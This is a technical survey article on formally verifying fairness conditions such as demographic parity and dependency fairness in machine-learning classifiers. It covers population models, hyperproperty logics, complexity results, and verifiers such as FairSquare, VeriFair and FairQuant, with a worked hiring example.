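# Verifying fairness and other distributional properties of machine-learning programs

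## The program, the population and the fairness condition

Employers, lenders and courts use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a job, a loan or bail. Much of this software comes from machine learning: a training algorithm fits the decision rule to past data, and no programmer writes the rule out by hand. Fairness verification is the attempt to prove or disprove that such a program meets a stated numerical requirement on how it treats groups of people. It grew out of program verification, the branch of computer science that proves facts about software, for instance that a program never divides by zero. (In model checking, a neighbouring branch, "fairness" usually means something unrelated, namely that no process waits forever for its turn.)

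A typical fairness condition requires that women get job offers at no less than 80% of the rate for men. These rates depend on who applies as well as on the program, so checking the condition also requires a description of the applicant population.

In *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) first framed fairness as a program verification problem with three inputs: a decision program, a population model and a condition on the probabilities of the program's outputs.

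### The three inputs

The decision program $f$ takes a record $v$ of a person's attributes and returns a decision, in the simplest case yes (1) or no (0). It is deterministic, so the same record always gets the same decision. Many trained classifiers, such as decision trees and simple neural networks, reduce to arithmetic and if-statements. Most classifiers have no loops, which makes them easier to analyze because loops are the hardest construct to verify.

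The population model is a probability distribution over records, usually written as a small program that takes no inputs, makes some random draws and returns one random person. It plays the role of a *precondition* in program verification. Verifiers prove that a program behaves correctly provided its inputs meet a precondition, which is ordinarily a logical statement such as "no applicant is both a woman and a priest". A population model instead states probabilities, such as that half the applicants are women and that ages follow a certain bell curve. Checking the program against a fixed dataset is easier, but the dataset may not represent the people whom the program will judge. Albarghouthi and colleagues imagined a government agency publishing a population model built from census data. Any organisation with a consequential algorithm would have to check the algorithm against that model.

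The third input plays the role of the *postcondition*, the statement that must hold after the program has run. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, the paper that introduced the first tool for the job, write the whole problem as a triple:

$$\{\,v \sim P_{\text{pop}}\,\}\quad r \leftarrow f(v)\quad \{\,\varphi\,\}$$

The task is to prove that the condition $\varphi$ holds of the probabilities of $r$, where $r$ is the result of running the program on a person $v$ drawn from the population model. The condition can be any inequality built by arithmetic from such probabilities and constants, or several inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". A requirement that covers five ethnic groups can therefore be written as a longer formula of the same kind.

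A small example from *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) illustrates this. The paper introduces a verifier called VeriFair and adapts the example from the FairSquare paper.

```
population model
    gender:      man or woman, probability 1/2 each
    rank:        normal(25, 10)
    experience:  normal(15, 5) for a man
                 normal(10, 5) for a woman

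decision program
    rank at most 5, or experience above 5:  hire
    anything else:                          reject
```

Rank is the applicant's college ranking, where a low number is good, and experience is in years. The two numbers in brackets are the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution (a bell curve). In this model, men and women come from equally good colleges, but men have five more years of experience on average. The model is crude, because a normal distribution has no lower limit and so about one woman in 44 has less than zero years of experience. This does no harm in a test case, and a verifier takes the population model as given anyway.

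### Three fairness conditions

The *selection rate* of a group is the probability that a member of it gets the favourable decision. With $G$ for the group of a randomly drawn person $V$, the selection rate of group $g$ is

$$s_g = \Pr[\,f(V) = 1 \mid G = g\,].$$

*Demographic parity* requires the groups' selection rates to be close. In the literature on verification this nearly always means that the selection ratio, the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the advantaged group's, reaches a threshold $\tau$:

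$$\frac{s_{\text{disadvantaged}}}{s_{\text{advantaged}}} \;\ge\; \tau.$$

The survey *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) reserves the name for exactly equal rates and notes that some researchers subtract one rate from the other instead of taking their ratio. The ratio condition is also one-sided, since a program that favoured the disadvantaged group ten to one would pass it. The FairSquare paper mentions that this can be fixed by requiring the inverse ratio to reach the threshold too.

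Bastani and colleagues describe the condition as requiring that at least $\tau$ women get an offer for every man who gets one. This is right only when equal numbers of men and women apply. If 900 men and 100 women apply and the program accepts everybody, the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates is 1, but nine men get offers for each woman who does.

*Equal opportunity* applies the same comparison to qualified people only:

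$$\frac{\Pr[\,f(V) = 1 \mid \text{disadvantaged, qualified}\,]}{\Pr[\,f(V) = 1 \mid \text{advantaged, qualified}\,]} \;\ge\; \tau.$$

Adding a qualification condition barely changes the verifier's task, which is still to bound two conditional probabilities and divide them. It does mean more work for whoever writes the population model, which must now determine whether each random person is qualified. The FairSquare experiments used a minimal test, counting everyone aged 18 or over as qualified.

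*Dependency fairness* is a different sort of condition. It requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender or race, get the same decision. If a record consists of a protected attribute $a$ and everything else $x$, then

$$f(x, a) = f(x, a') \quad \text{for all } x, a, a'.$$

This formula contains no probabilities, so it requires no population model. The condition compares pairs of runs, which makes it a hyperproperty, a requirement on a program's runs taken together. It fails if even one of these pairs has different outcomes. Dependency fairness is a strict form of *individual fairness*, the broader idea that similar people should get similar decisions. In Albarghouthi and colleagues' version of individual fairness, the probability that two similar people get different decisions must be less than some small $\epsilon$.

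The survey by Pitoura and colleagues describes a roughly parallel pair of concepts in American law. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, while *disparate impact* means that outcomes differ by group even though the same rule applies to everyone. The leading case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), about an employer that shut out Black applicants by requiring a high-school diploma for unskilled work. Dependency fairness resembles a ban on disparate treatment, and demographic parity resembles a limit on disparate impact.

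### Where 0.8 comes from

The usual threshold, 0.8, comes from US employment regulation. In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the departments of Labor and Justice issued joint rules on hiring tests, in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the "four-fifths rule" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), federal enforcers generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This rule of thumb for enforcement compares each group with whichever group has the highest rate, whereas verification papers usually fix the two groups in advance.

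The guidelines lost much of their official backing in 2026. On June 9 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they were unlawful and unconstitutional, and the federal personnel office, OPM, later removed references to them from its regulations. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The National Law Review had reported in July that the EEOC planned for the rescission to take effect in January 2027 and not to change other agencies' use of the guidelines.

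The user supplies $\tau$ as an input to the verifier. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call 0.8 a common choice. The FairSquare benchmark, on which Bastani and colleagues also tested VeriFair, uses 0.85.

### The hiring example by hand

The hiring example is small enough to solve exactly, so it is a useful check on methods meant for larger examples. The probability of rejection is easier to calculate than the probability of being hired. The program rejects a person only if their college rank is above 5 *and* they have 5 years of experience or less. Within each gender, the model draws the two attributes independently, so the probability of rejection is the product of the probabilities of these two conditions.

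A rank of 5 lies two standard deviations below the mean of 25, so about 97.7% of people, men and women alike, have a rank above 5. Five years of experience lies two standard deviations below the men's mean of 15 but only one below the women's mean of 10. About 2.3% of men therefore fall at or under five years, against 15.9% of women. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function (the probability that a draw lands no more than a given number of standard deviations above the mean), the selection rates are

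$$s_{\text{men}} = 1 - \Phi(2)\,\Phi(-2) \approx 1 - 0.977 \times 0.023 \approx 0.978,$$

$$s_{\text{women}} = 1 - \Phi(2)\,\Phi(-1) \approx 1 - 0.977 \times 0.159 \approx 0.845,$$

and the selection ratio is $0.845 / 0.978 \approx 0.864$.

The program satisfies demographic parity at a threshold of 0.8 and violates it at 0.9. The *margin*, the distance between the true value and the threshold, is about 0.064 in the first case and 0.036 in the second. At the benchmark's threshold of 0.85, the program would pass by only 0.014. A verifier that works with estimates needs much more precise estimates when the margin is small.

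The program rejects about 22 of every 1,000 men and about 155 of every 1,000 women, seven times as many. It can therefore look nearly even-handed or badly lopsided, depending on whether one takes the ratio of acceptance rates or of rejection rates. The definition stipulates the ratio for the favourable decision (here, acceptance).

The decision program uses only rank and experience, not gender, so it automatically satisfies dependency fairness. It still fails demographic parity at 0.9 because experience is correlated with gender in this population. Pitoura and colleagues give the standard real-world example of a postcode that reveals ethnicity because one group makes up most of a neighbourhood. The effect also appeared in the FairSquare experiments, on classifiers trained to predict high incomes from real data. None of the decision trees used a person's sex, but several were unfair at the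 0.85 threshold under population models that linked sex to the other attributes. Boetius and colleagues conclude that dependency fairness is insufficient as a notion of fairness, since anyone can satisfy it trivially by withholding the protected attribute from the classifier.

Equal opportunity gives yet another answer for the same program, and that answer depends on what "qualified" means. If it means more than five years of experience, the program hires every qualified person, so both rates are 1 and so is their ratio. If three years are enough, the rates are about 0.986 for qualified men and 0.917 for qualified women. The ratio is then about 0.93, which passes even with a threshold of 0.9.

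The arithmetic was easy because each test in the program uses only one attribute. The original FairSquare program instead compares experience with college rank, hiring anyone whose years of experience minus rank exceed −5. The boundary between hired and rejected applicants is then diagonal in the plane of rank and experience, so multiplying two separate probabilities no longer gives the answer. Real classifiers have many such boundaries in many dimensions, which is why the problem requires verifiers.

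### Kinds of verifier and kinds of guarantee

A *white-box* verifier uses the program's code or, for a neural network, its weights (the numbers learned in training). FairSquare, for example, translates both the decision program and the population model into logical formulas. A *black-box* verifier uses only the program's outputs for chosen inputs. VeriFair is a black-box verifier, and all it needs from the population model is randomly sampled people. It could check the hiring program without access to the two if-conditions.

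A verifier is *sound* if it never gives a wrong verdict. Boetius and colleagues apply the word to both verdicts, so a sound verifier's proofs are valid and its counterexamples are genuine. Bastani and colleagues use "sound" only for the reliability of the verdict "fair", and "precise" for that of "unfair". The broader sense is more useful, since wrongly calling a program "unfair" is also an error.

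Some verifiers are only *probably sound*: they may give a wrong verdict, but with at most a probability $\Delta$ that the user chooses beforehand. If $Y$ is the true answer and $\hat{Y}$ the verifier's, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[\,\hat{Y} = Y\,] \;\ge\; 1 - \Delta.$$

The probability in this formula is over the verifier's random samples, since the program itself either meets the condition or does not. Suppose someone draws 50 men and 50 women from the hiring model, runs the program on each and divides the two observed rates. The true ratio is 0.864, but the observed ratio will fall below 0.8 about 12% of the time, and the verdict "unfair" will then be wrong. A probably sound verifier keeps sampling until it can bound the risk of such an error by $\Delta$. Bastani and colleagues mostly ran VeriFair with $\Delta = 10^{-10}$.

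Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a verifier that never answers is sound. A verifier is *complete* if it always reaches a verdict in finite time. Completeness claims in this field are conditional, and a recurring condition is that the true value must not equal the threshold exactly. FairSquare needs this condition, and so does VeriFair for its weaker guarantee of finishing with probability 1, because both narrow the selection ratio down to an interval and stop when the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold $\tau$. If the threshold in the hiring example were exactly the true ratio, 0.86416…, the interval would keep shrinking but always contain the threshold.

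## What one run, two runs or many runs can refute

A run, or trace, is one execution of a program, recorded from its input to its output. For a classifier, a run is one person's record and the decision on it. The number of runs needed to show, from a program's behaviour alone, that it breaks a requirement depends on the requirement. One run can show that a program breaks a safety rule, and two can show that it breaks dependency fairness. No finite number can show that it breaks demographic parity over a continuous population, so verifying demographic parity requires different methods.

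### One run

A *trace property* is a requirement that each run meets or fails on its own, such as "the program never rejects anyone with 20 or more years of experience". A single run that rejects an applicant with 25 years of experience refutes it, whatever the program does with other applicants.

Computer scientists divide trace properties into two kinds. A *safety* property forbids a bad event that happens at some identifiable point, so a finite stretch of one run can show a violation. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the program finishing. No finite stretch of a run can refute it, because the good event might still happen later. Classifiers without loops always finish, so their interesting trace properties are safety properties.

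Let $S$ be the set of runs a program can have and $T$ the set of runs the requirement allows. The program meets the trace property exactly when $S \subseteq T$, so removing runs from a program that meets the property cannot make it violate the property.

### Two runs

Dependency fairness requires a program to make the same decision for any two people who differ only in a protected attribute. A single run cannot refute it, because a program that gives everybody the observed decision would produce the same run and would be fair. Two runs can refute it, for example if a woman and a man have otherwise identical records and the program hires only one of them. Two runs are also enough when the attribute has more than two values, because if the decisions for five ethnic groups are not all equal, at least two of them differ. Researchers call a requirement a *2-safety* property if every violation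 shows up in at most two runs.

A standard trick, *self-composition*, reduces this to a problem about single runs. A new program $g$ takes $x$, $a$ and $a'$, runs $f$ on both $(x,a)$ and $(x,a')$, and returns whether the decisions agree. Then $f$ satisfies dependency fairness exactly when $g$ never returns "disagree", which is an ordinary safety property. The drawback is that $g$ is twice the size of $f$.

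### Why no finite number of runs refutes demographic parity

Suppose that a tester has observed $n$ runs $(v_1, r_1), \dots, (v_n, r_n)$, and that the population is continuous, so that every single record has probability zero. The hiring example has such a population, since the chance that a normal draw lands on exactly 25 is zero. Now compare two programs that both reproduce the observations:

$$A(v) = \begin{cases} r_i & \text{if } v = v_i \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad B(v) = \begin{cases} r_i & \text{if } v = v_i \\ 1 & \text{for any other man} \\ 0 & \text{for any other woman} \end{cases}$$

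The $n$ observed records together still have probability zero, so they do not affect either group's selection rate. Program $A$ accepts men and women with probability 1, so its selection ratio is 1. Program $B$ accepts men with probability 1 and women with probability 0, so its ratio is 0. Both programs are consistent with the observations, so the observations neither refute nor prove demographic parity at any threshold above 0 and up to 1.

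Choosing the records cleverly, or choosing each one based on the previous outputs, does not help. $A$ and $B$ give the same outputs, so the tester would have run both on the same records. A million hired men and a million rejected women would convince anyone, provided the tester had drawn them at random, but the conclusion would be a statistical inference, which sampling methods can only make *probably* sound.

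Programs $A$ and $B$ make exceptions at $n$ isolated points. Real classifiers are more regular, and a tester who knows how they are regular can sometimes refute demographic parity with very few runs. Suppose the tester knows that a program hires everyone above some cut-off in years of experience and nobody below it, but doesn't know the cut-off. The tester tries an applicant with 8 years, who is rejected, and one with 9, who is hired. In the population of the hiring example, 65.5% of women have more than 8 years and 88.5% of men have at least 9. The women's selection rate is therefore at most 0.655 and the men's at least 0.885, so the ratio is at most 0.74, which refutes demographic parity at 0.8.

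White-box verifiers get facts of this sort by analyzing the program itself. They prove that the program makes the same decision for every input in a *box*, a region where each variable lies between a lower and an upper limit. A box can have positive probability, unlike a point.

The proof also fails for a finite population with known probabilities. Let $A_g$ be the probability that a member of group $g$ is someone whom the tester has seen accepted, and $R_g$ the probability that the member is someone whom the tester has seen rejected. Even if everybody else in the disadvantaged group were accepted and everybody else in the advantaged group rejected, the selection ratio could not exceed

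$$\frac{1 - R_{\text{disadvantaged}}}{A_{\text{advantaged}}}.$$

Once this bound drops below $\tau$, the runs have refuted the condition.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses a toy neural network that decides whether to hire applicants based on an interview score from 1 to 5, whole years of experience from 0 to 5, and gender, which gives 60 possible applicants. Running the network on all of them shows that it hires 28 of the 30 women and 22 of the 30 men. If all 60 are equally likely, the selection ratio is $22/28 \approx 0.786$, with men as the disadvantaged group, so the network narrowly fails demographic parity at a threshold of 0.8. Refuting demographic parity takes at least 36 runs, covering all 8 rejected men and all 28 hired women, because omitting any one of them raises the upper bound on the ratio above 0.8. Refuting dependency fairness takes only two runs, because the network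 hires a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience but rejects a man with the same score and experience.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so every real population model is finite, but this helps little in practice. One of the standard credit-risk test problems in the same paper has more than 435 trillion possible applicants.

### Hyperproperties

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the general concept in *Hyperproperties* (2010). A trace property is a set of runs, and a *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of runs. A program satisfies a hyperproperty when its set of runs $S$ is one of those sets. The requirement can therefore involve comparing runs with each other or summarising all of them.

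Their example of a summary is mean response time. Suppose a service contract requires a mean of at most one second. A single five-second response does not by itself break the contract, because nine others at half a second each would bring the mean down to 0.95 seconds. It would break a contract that requires *every* response to take at most one second, which is a trace property. Removing runs can also violate the contract on the mean, because without the nine quick responses the mean would be five seconds.

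The concept comes from computer security, where the standard example is *noninterference*. It requires that secret inputs do not affect what an outsider can observe. If the secret input is gender and the observation is the hiring decision, noninterference is dependency fairness.

Demographic parity does not quite fit the original definition, because a set of runs records which runs are possible but not how often they happen. In the hiring example, if the women's mean experience rises from 10 years to 15, the same as the men's, the selection ratio goes from 0.864 to 1. But the set of possible runs does not change, because a normal distribution can produce any number. The literature calls a requirement that depends on both the runs and their probabilities a *probabilistic hyperproperty*.

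### Logics for comparing probabilities

A computer can check such requirements automatically only if they are written in a formal language. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) proposed the first logic for this purpose. It describes *Markov chains*, systems with finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. An older logic, PCTL, can express that the probability of reaching some outcome from a given state is, say, at least 0.9. HyperPCTL can also compare the probabilities from two starting states.

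In the paper's own example, an outcome $a$ must be equally likely from every initial state. There are two such states. From one, the chain reaches $a$ with probability $0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, and from the other with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, so the requirement holds. HyperPCTL also allows multiplication by constants, which is all that demographic parity needs. With one starting state for a random woman and one for a random man, the condition is

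$$\forall \sigma\, \forall \sigma'.\; (\mathit{woman}_{\sigma} \wedge \mathit{man}_{\sigma'}) \Rightarrow \mathbb{P}(\Diamond\, \mathit{hired}_{\sigma}) \ge 0.8 \cdot \mathbb{P}(\Diamond\, \mathit{hired}_{\sigma'}),$$

where $\Diamond$ means "eventually".

One of Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's privacy examples has almost the same form as demographic parity, though they do not discuss fairness. In a survey about an embarrassing activity, each participant secretly flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and let the second flip decide between "yes" and "no". The probability of a "yes" is 3/4 for someone who did the activity and 1/4 for someone who did not. The privacy condition limits the ratio between these two probabilities to 3, just as demographic parity limits the ratio between two selection rates.

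An algorithm can decide whether a finite Markov chain satisfies any given HyperPCTL formula. It makes one copy of the chain for each quantifier ("for all $\sigma$") and tracks the copies together, so with two quantifiers a chain of 1,000 states becomes one of a million. For a fixed formula, the running time is polynomial in the size of the chain. The problem gets much harder as the number of quantifiers grows. In that number it is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

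Difficulties arise when the model leaves some choices open. A *Markov decision process* is a Markov chain in which, at some states, a rule called a *scheduler* picks an action that determines the probabilities of the next step. In a fairness problem, a scheduler could stand for whatever the population model does not specify, such as a proportion known only to within a range.

Two groups took this step independently. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extended HyperPCTL with statements about all schedulers or some scheduler. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduced a different logic, PHL (Probabilistic Hyper Logic). PHL can quantify over single runs as well as schedulers, so a formula can match two runs step by step and then compare probabilities. In one of the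 paper's examples, a car may swerve into the opposite lane when another car is coming. The formula is true if there are two ways of driving that differ only in this manoeuvre, and the one with the manoeuvre has the higher probability of an accident.

Both groups proved that their logics are undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every formula and every Markov decision process. Dimitrova and colleagues proved this for PHL by encoding in it a problem about randomised automata already known to be undecidable. The difficulty arises because there are infinitely many schedulers that have memory and can make random choices. If schedulers can use neither, only finitely many remain, and both logics become decidable.

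That restriction can change the answer, as a small example by Ábrahám and colleagues shows. At each step, a scheduler can either stay put or move to a goal, and the question is whether some scheduler reaches the goal with probability exactly 0.5. A scheduler with neither memory nor randomness reaches it with probability 0 or 1. One that has no memory but flips a coin at every step eventually reaches it with probability 1. Getting 0.5 takes both memory and randomness. For example, the scheduler can flip a coin once, at the start, and then either move to the goal or stay put forever, depending on the result.

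Recent work has instead restricted the formulas. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) allows all schedulers, but only formulas that compare weighted sums of the probabilities of reaching given outcomes. Demographic parity can be written this way. One of the paper's examples requires an outcome to be at least twice as likely from one starting state as from another under every scheduler, which is a selection ratio with a threshold of 2.

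To check the hiring version, the algorithm looks for the scheduler that makes

$$\Pr[\text{hired} \mid \text{start as a woman}] - 0.8 \cdot \Pr[\text{hired} \mid \text{start as a man}]$$

as small as possible. If even the minimum is not negative, the requirement holds. A scheduler with memory can remember where it started, so the problem splits into the lowest possible hiring rate for women and the highest possible rate for men, and standard methods compute each in polynomial time. The answer is correspondingly cautious, since it allows for open choices that all go against women and in favour of men. Oddly enough, banning memory and chance makes some questions harder. Deciding whether two probabilities can be *equal* becomes NP-complete, because the algorithm can no longer hit a value in the middle by mixing two extreme schedulers.

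The paper's motivating example resembles a population model with an uncertain proportion. Von Neumann's trick makes a fair coin out of a biased one: flip twice, take the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. What if the bias itself wanders between 0.59 and 0.61? Gerlach and colleagues proved automatically that the two outcomes are then no longer exactly equally likely, but that their probabilities differ by at most 0.05. (A hand calculation puts the worst case at about 0.042.)

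Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, have since extended the method to several comparisons at once and to events that must recur forever. They say the method is efficient mainly because, in this fragment, each probability can be computed separately on the original model once the scheduler is fixed, without tracking several copies together. On the benchmark problems within the fragment, their program is orders of magnitude faster than solvers for the general logics.

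The hard part of fairness verification is computing the two selection rates. A neural network with a dozen numerical inputs has too many possible inputs for a computer to list. Comparing the rates adds little difficulty, at least for a finite model whose states can be listed.

### Searching and counting

Most research on verifying neural networks concerns *robustness*. A network is robust at an input $x$ if no input within a small distance $\delta$ of $x$ gets a different decision. Checking this is a search problem, and a verifier can stop as soon as it finds one bad input. To verify demographic parity, the verifier has to measure how many women are rejected, because a single rejected woman does not refute it.

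Complexity theory describes this difference with two classes of problems, NP and #P ("sharp P"). NP contains the problems of deciding whether a solution exists, where any proposed solution can be checked quickly. #P contains the matching problems of counting *how many* solutions exist. For a logical formula with yes-or-no variables, the NP problem is to decide whether any assignment of values makes the formula true, and the #P problem is to count the assignments that do. A problem is #P-complete if it belongs to #P and every other problem in #P reduces to it. A fast algorithm for one such problem would also solve every problem in NP quickly, since counting the solutions shows whether there are any.

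Marzari and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the inputs on which a neural network violates a safety property is #P-complete. Deciding whether any such input exists is NP-complete.

Exact fairness verification is, in general, about as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even though the verifier only has to answer yes or no. Suppose each applicant has 20 yes-or-no attributes besides gender, with all combinations equally likely. The program hires every man, and hires a woman exactly when her attributes make some logical formula true. The men's selection rate is 1, so the selection ratio equals the formula's number of solutions divided by $2^{20}$ (about a million). An exact verifier can be asked whether the ratio reaches 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. About 21 questions are enough to find the exact number of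 solutions. A verifier that was fast for every program and every threshold would therefore provide a fast way to count solutions, and hardly anyone in the field believes one exists.

These are worst-case results about exact answers. A particular classifier may still be easy to verify, or rough bounds may be enough because the margin is wide. Practical verifiers for demographic parity rely on these two possibilities.

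### Verifiers for pairs of runs

Dependency fairness is one of the easier properties to refute, because one bad pair of inputs is enough. Even so, robustness verifiers are poorly suited to it. Kim and colleagues point out that a robustness verifier checks a small neighbourhood around one given person, whereas dependency fairness covers everybody. Stretching the neighbourhood to all possible inputs would require the same decision for the whole population. They also tried self-composition, merging two copies of a network into one and passing it to α-β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier. It found counterexamples within seconds but then stopped, and gave no results for the rest of the population.

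FairQuant is a white-box verifier. It takes a box of applicants and sets the protected attribute, here gender, first to one value and then to the other. For each version, it propagates lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer to get an interval guaranteed to contain every possible output. An output above 0 means "hire" and one below 0 means "reject". If both intervals lie above 0, or both below, everyone in the box gets the same decision under either gender, and FairQuant certifies the box as fair. If one interval lies above 0 and the other below, changing gender changes the decision for everyone in the box, and FairQuant counts the box as unfair. Otherwise, it splits the box in half and repeats the analysis on each half.

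On the toy network with 60 applicants, FairQuant first analyzes everybody together and gets the intervals $[-0.2, 2.64]$ for women and $[-0.8, 2.368]$ for men. Both contain 0, so the result is undecided. FairQuant then chooses which attribute to cut by multiplying each attribute's range by its estimated influence on the output. It cuts the interview score, whose product is 2.4, compared with 1.2 for experience. For scores of 4 and 5, the new intervals are $[1.49, 2.65]$ and $[1.0, 2.36]$. The network hires all of these applicants, so FairQuant certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%, as fair. The next cut isolates a score of 3, which lets FairQuant certify another 20%. For the remaining scores of 1 and 2, the network is unfair to half of the 12 pairs.

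FairQuant therefore reports shares as well as a verdict: a guaranteed minimum for the fair part of the input space, a guaranteed minimum for the unfair part, and an undecided remainder. Kim and colleagues tested it on 32 networks trained on four standard datasets, with a limit of 30 minutes each, against an earlier verifier called Fairify. Fairify translates the network exactly into logical formulas and hands them to a solver. FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32 networks and Fairify for 20. Five of the networks show how much the results vary:

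| Task (protected attribute) | Input attributes | Hidden neurons | Fair, FairQuant | Unfair, FairQuant | Undecided, FairQuant | Time, FairQuant | Fair, Fairify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing (age) | 16 | 32 | 96.27% | 0% | 3.72% | 1 s | 77.25% |
| Credit risk (age) | 20 | 50 | 32.67% | 0% | 67.33% | 10 s | 0% |
| Income (gender) | 13 | 24 | 90.68% | 0% | 9.31% | 3 s | 0.03% |
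| Income (gender) | 13 | 128 | 19.12% | 0% | 80.87% | 4 min | 0% |
| Reoffending (race) | 6 | 10,000 | 97.59% | 2.40% | 0% | 101 s | 0% |

FairQuant is fast compared with older tools. According to Kim and colleagues, the verifier Libra needs several hours for a network with 20 hidden neurons, and DeepGemini had been tried only on networks of up to about 250. But the largest network in the table, with 10,000 neurons, also has the fewest input attributes. FairQuant divides up the input space, so the number of attributes probably matters more than the number of neurons. Its success on that network therefore does not show that it can handle networks with many inputs.

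A network with a zero in the "unfair" column may still be far from fair, because FairQuant counts a box as unfair only if *every* applicant in it is affected. Once it has halved a box 15 times, it also tests up to ten random applicants, and if one of them is a counterexample, it leaves the box undecided. On the income network with 128 neurons, FairQuant found 71,012 counterexamples but reports 0% unfair. The true share of fair treatment for this network could be anywhere from 19% to almost 100%.

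FairQuant treats all combinations of attributes as equally likely, so its percentages, such as the 19%, are shares of possible records, many of which describe nobody, although the paper speaks of the percentage of individuals. According to the paper, the method extends easily to other distributions. With a population model instead of a uniform distribution, FairQuant would bound the probability that a random person's decision depends on the protected attribute. That probability is a distributional property, and computing it exactly is again a counting problem.

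A weakness of the design is that it bounds the two versions of the network separately and compares them only at the end. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the *difference* between the two at every neuron. When the bounds are too loose, its verifier, SABRE, splits the problem by whether the difference at some chosen neuron is positive or negative. Earlier methods split on whether the neuron itself is active. In a tiny example, the earlier split bounds the output difference by $[-0.15, 0.15]$, and SABRE's split bounds it by $[-0.067, 0.15]$.

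SABRE is designed to verify *global robustness*, which requires that any two inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other give outputs that differ by at most $\delta$. The tests covered 817 such problems, on networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons for aircraft collision avoidance and image recognition. RaVeN, an earlier verifier that does no splitting, solved 115 of them. SABRE solved another 204, while two versions that split on individual neurons added 93 and 98. On one of the image datasets, CIFAR-10, SABRE did worse than both. More than 60% of the problems remained unsolved, and the method is incomplete, so more time would not necessarily settle them.

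None of these tests concerned fairness, but global robustness becomes a form of individual fairness with a small change, which is to let the protected attribute vary freely while holding everything else equal or nearly equal. Even then, a small difference between two scores could lead to different decisions if the cut-off lies between them.

### Withholding the protected attribute

Boetius and colleagues objected that a program trivially satisfies dependency fairness if it never receives the protected attribute. They are right about the definition, but the objection has less force against the verifiers, because programs often do receive the attribute. All 32 networks in the FairQuant tests took it as an input, and all 32 violated dependency fairness. Someone who inherits such a network and cannot retrain it may want to know where and how often it goes wrong. FairQuant would struggle with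 the trivial case, though. If a network ignores gender, the two intervals are identical, but both contain 0 for a box that straddles the line between "hire" and "reject", so the box stays undecided however often FairQuant cuts it. A verifier that tracks differences would find a difference of zero at every neuron and finish at once.

There can also be good reasons to use the attribute. If the hiring program required more than 0 years of experience from women and still more than 5 from men, the selection rates under the population model would be exactly equal, at 0.978 each, and the selection ratio would rise from 0.864 to 1. But dependency fairness rules out this remedy, because about 13% of women would get an offer that they would not have got as men with the same record.

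Another response is to strengthen the definition. Kim and colleagues describe dependency fairness as a non-probabilistic form of *counterfactual fairness*, the requirement that a person would have got the same decision had they belonged to the other group. The two differ when the protected attribute influences other attributes. Suppose the original hiring program rejects a woman with a college rank of 25 and four years of experience. If gender causes the five-year gap in experience in the population model, then as a man she would have had nine years and got the job. The program doesn't use gender, so it satisfies dependency fairness, but it fails counterfactual fairness, and withholding the attribute doesn't change that. The stronger condition also requires somebody to supply a causal model of the population, and no verifier can check whether that model is right.

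## General methods for reasoning about probabilistic programs

Computing a selection rate is one case of an older problem in computer science, finding the probability that a program with random inputs ends in a given state. There are several general methods for doing this. Most are easy to apply to the small hiring example but hard to apply to a trained classifier, for different reasons.

### From one distribution to another

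Running the population model and then the decision program amounts to a single *probabilistic program*, which takes no input and returns a random decision. It turns a distribution over records into a distribution over decisions. The probability of each decision is the total probability of the records that lead to it:

$$\Pr[f(V) = 1] = \Pr[\,V \in \{v : f(v) = 1\}\,].$$

In the hiring example, the women's rank and experience follow a bell-shaped joint distribution. The program turns this distribution into two probabilities, 0.845 for "hire" and 0.155 for "reject".

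Dexter Kozen gave probabilistic programs a mathematical semantics in 1981. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the FairSquare paper, describes the idea informally: one can imagine making all the random draws before the program starts and storing them in a list. The program is then an ordinary deterministic one that reads the list.

### Removing the conditional probabilities

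Most of these methods compute the probability of an event, such as "the person is a woman and gets hired". Demographic parity compares conditional probabilities, so it has to be rewritten first. By the definition of conditional probability, the condition is

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{hired and woman}] \,/\, \Pr[\text{woman}]}{\Pr[\text{hired and man}] \,/\, \Pr[\text{man}]} \ge \tau,$$

and rearranging the fractions gives

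$$\frac{\Pr[\text{hired and woman}] \cdot \Pr[\text{man}]}{\Pr[\text{hired and man}] \cdot \Pr[\text{woman}]} \ge \tau.$$

With two groups, $\Pr[\text{man}] = 1 - \Pr[\text{woman}]$, so only three probabilities are unknown. In the hiring example, half the applicants are women, so the left-hand side is $(0.4225 \times 0.5)/(0.4889 \times 0.5) \approx 0.864$, as before.

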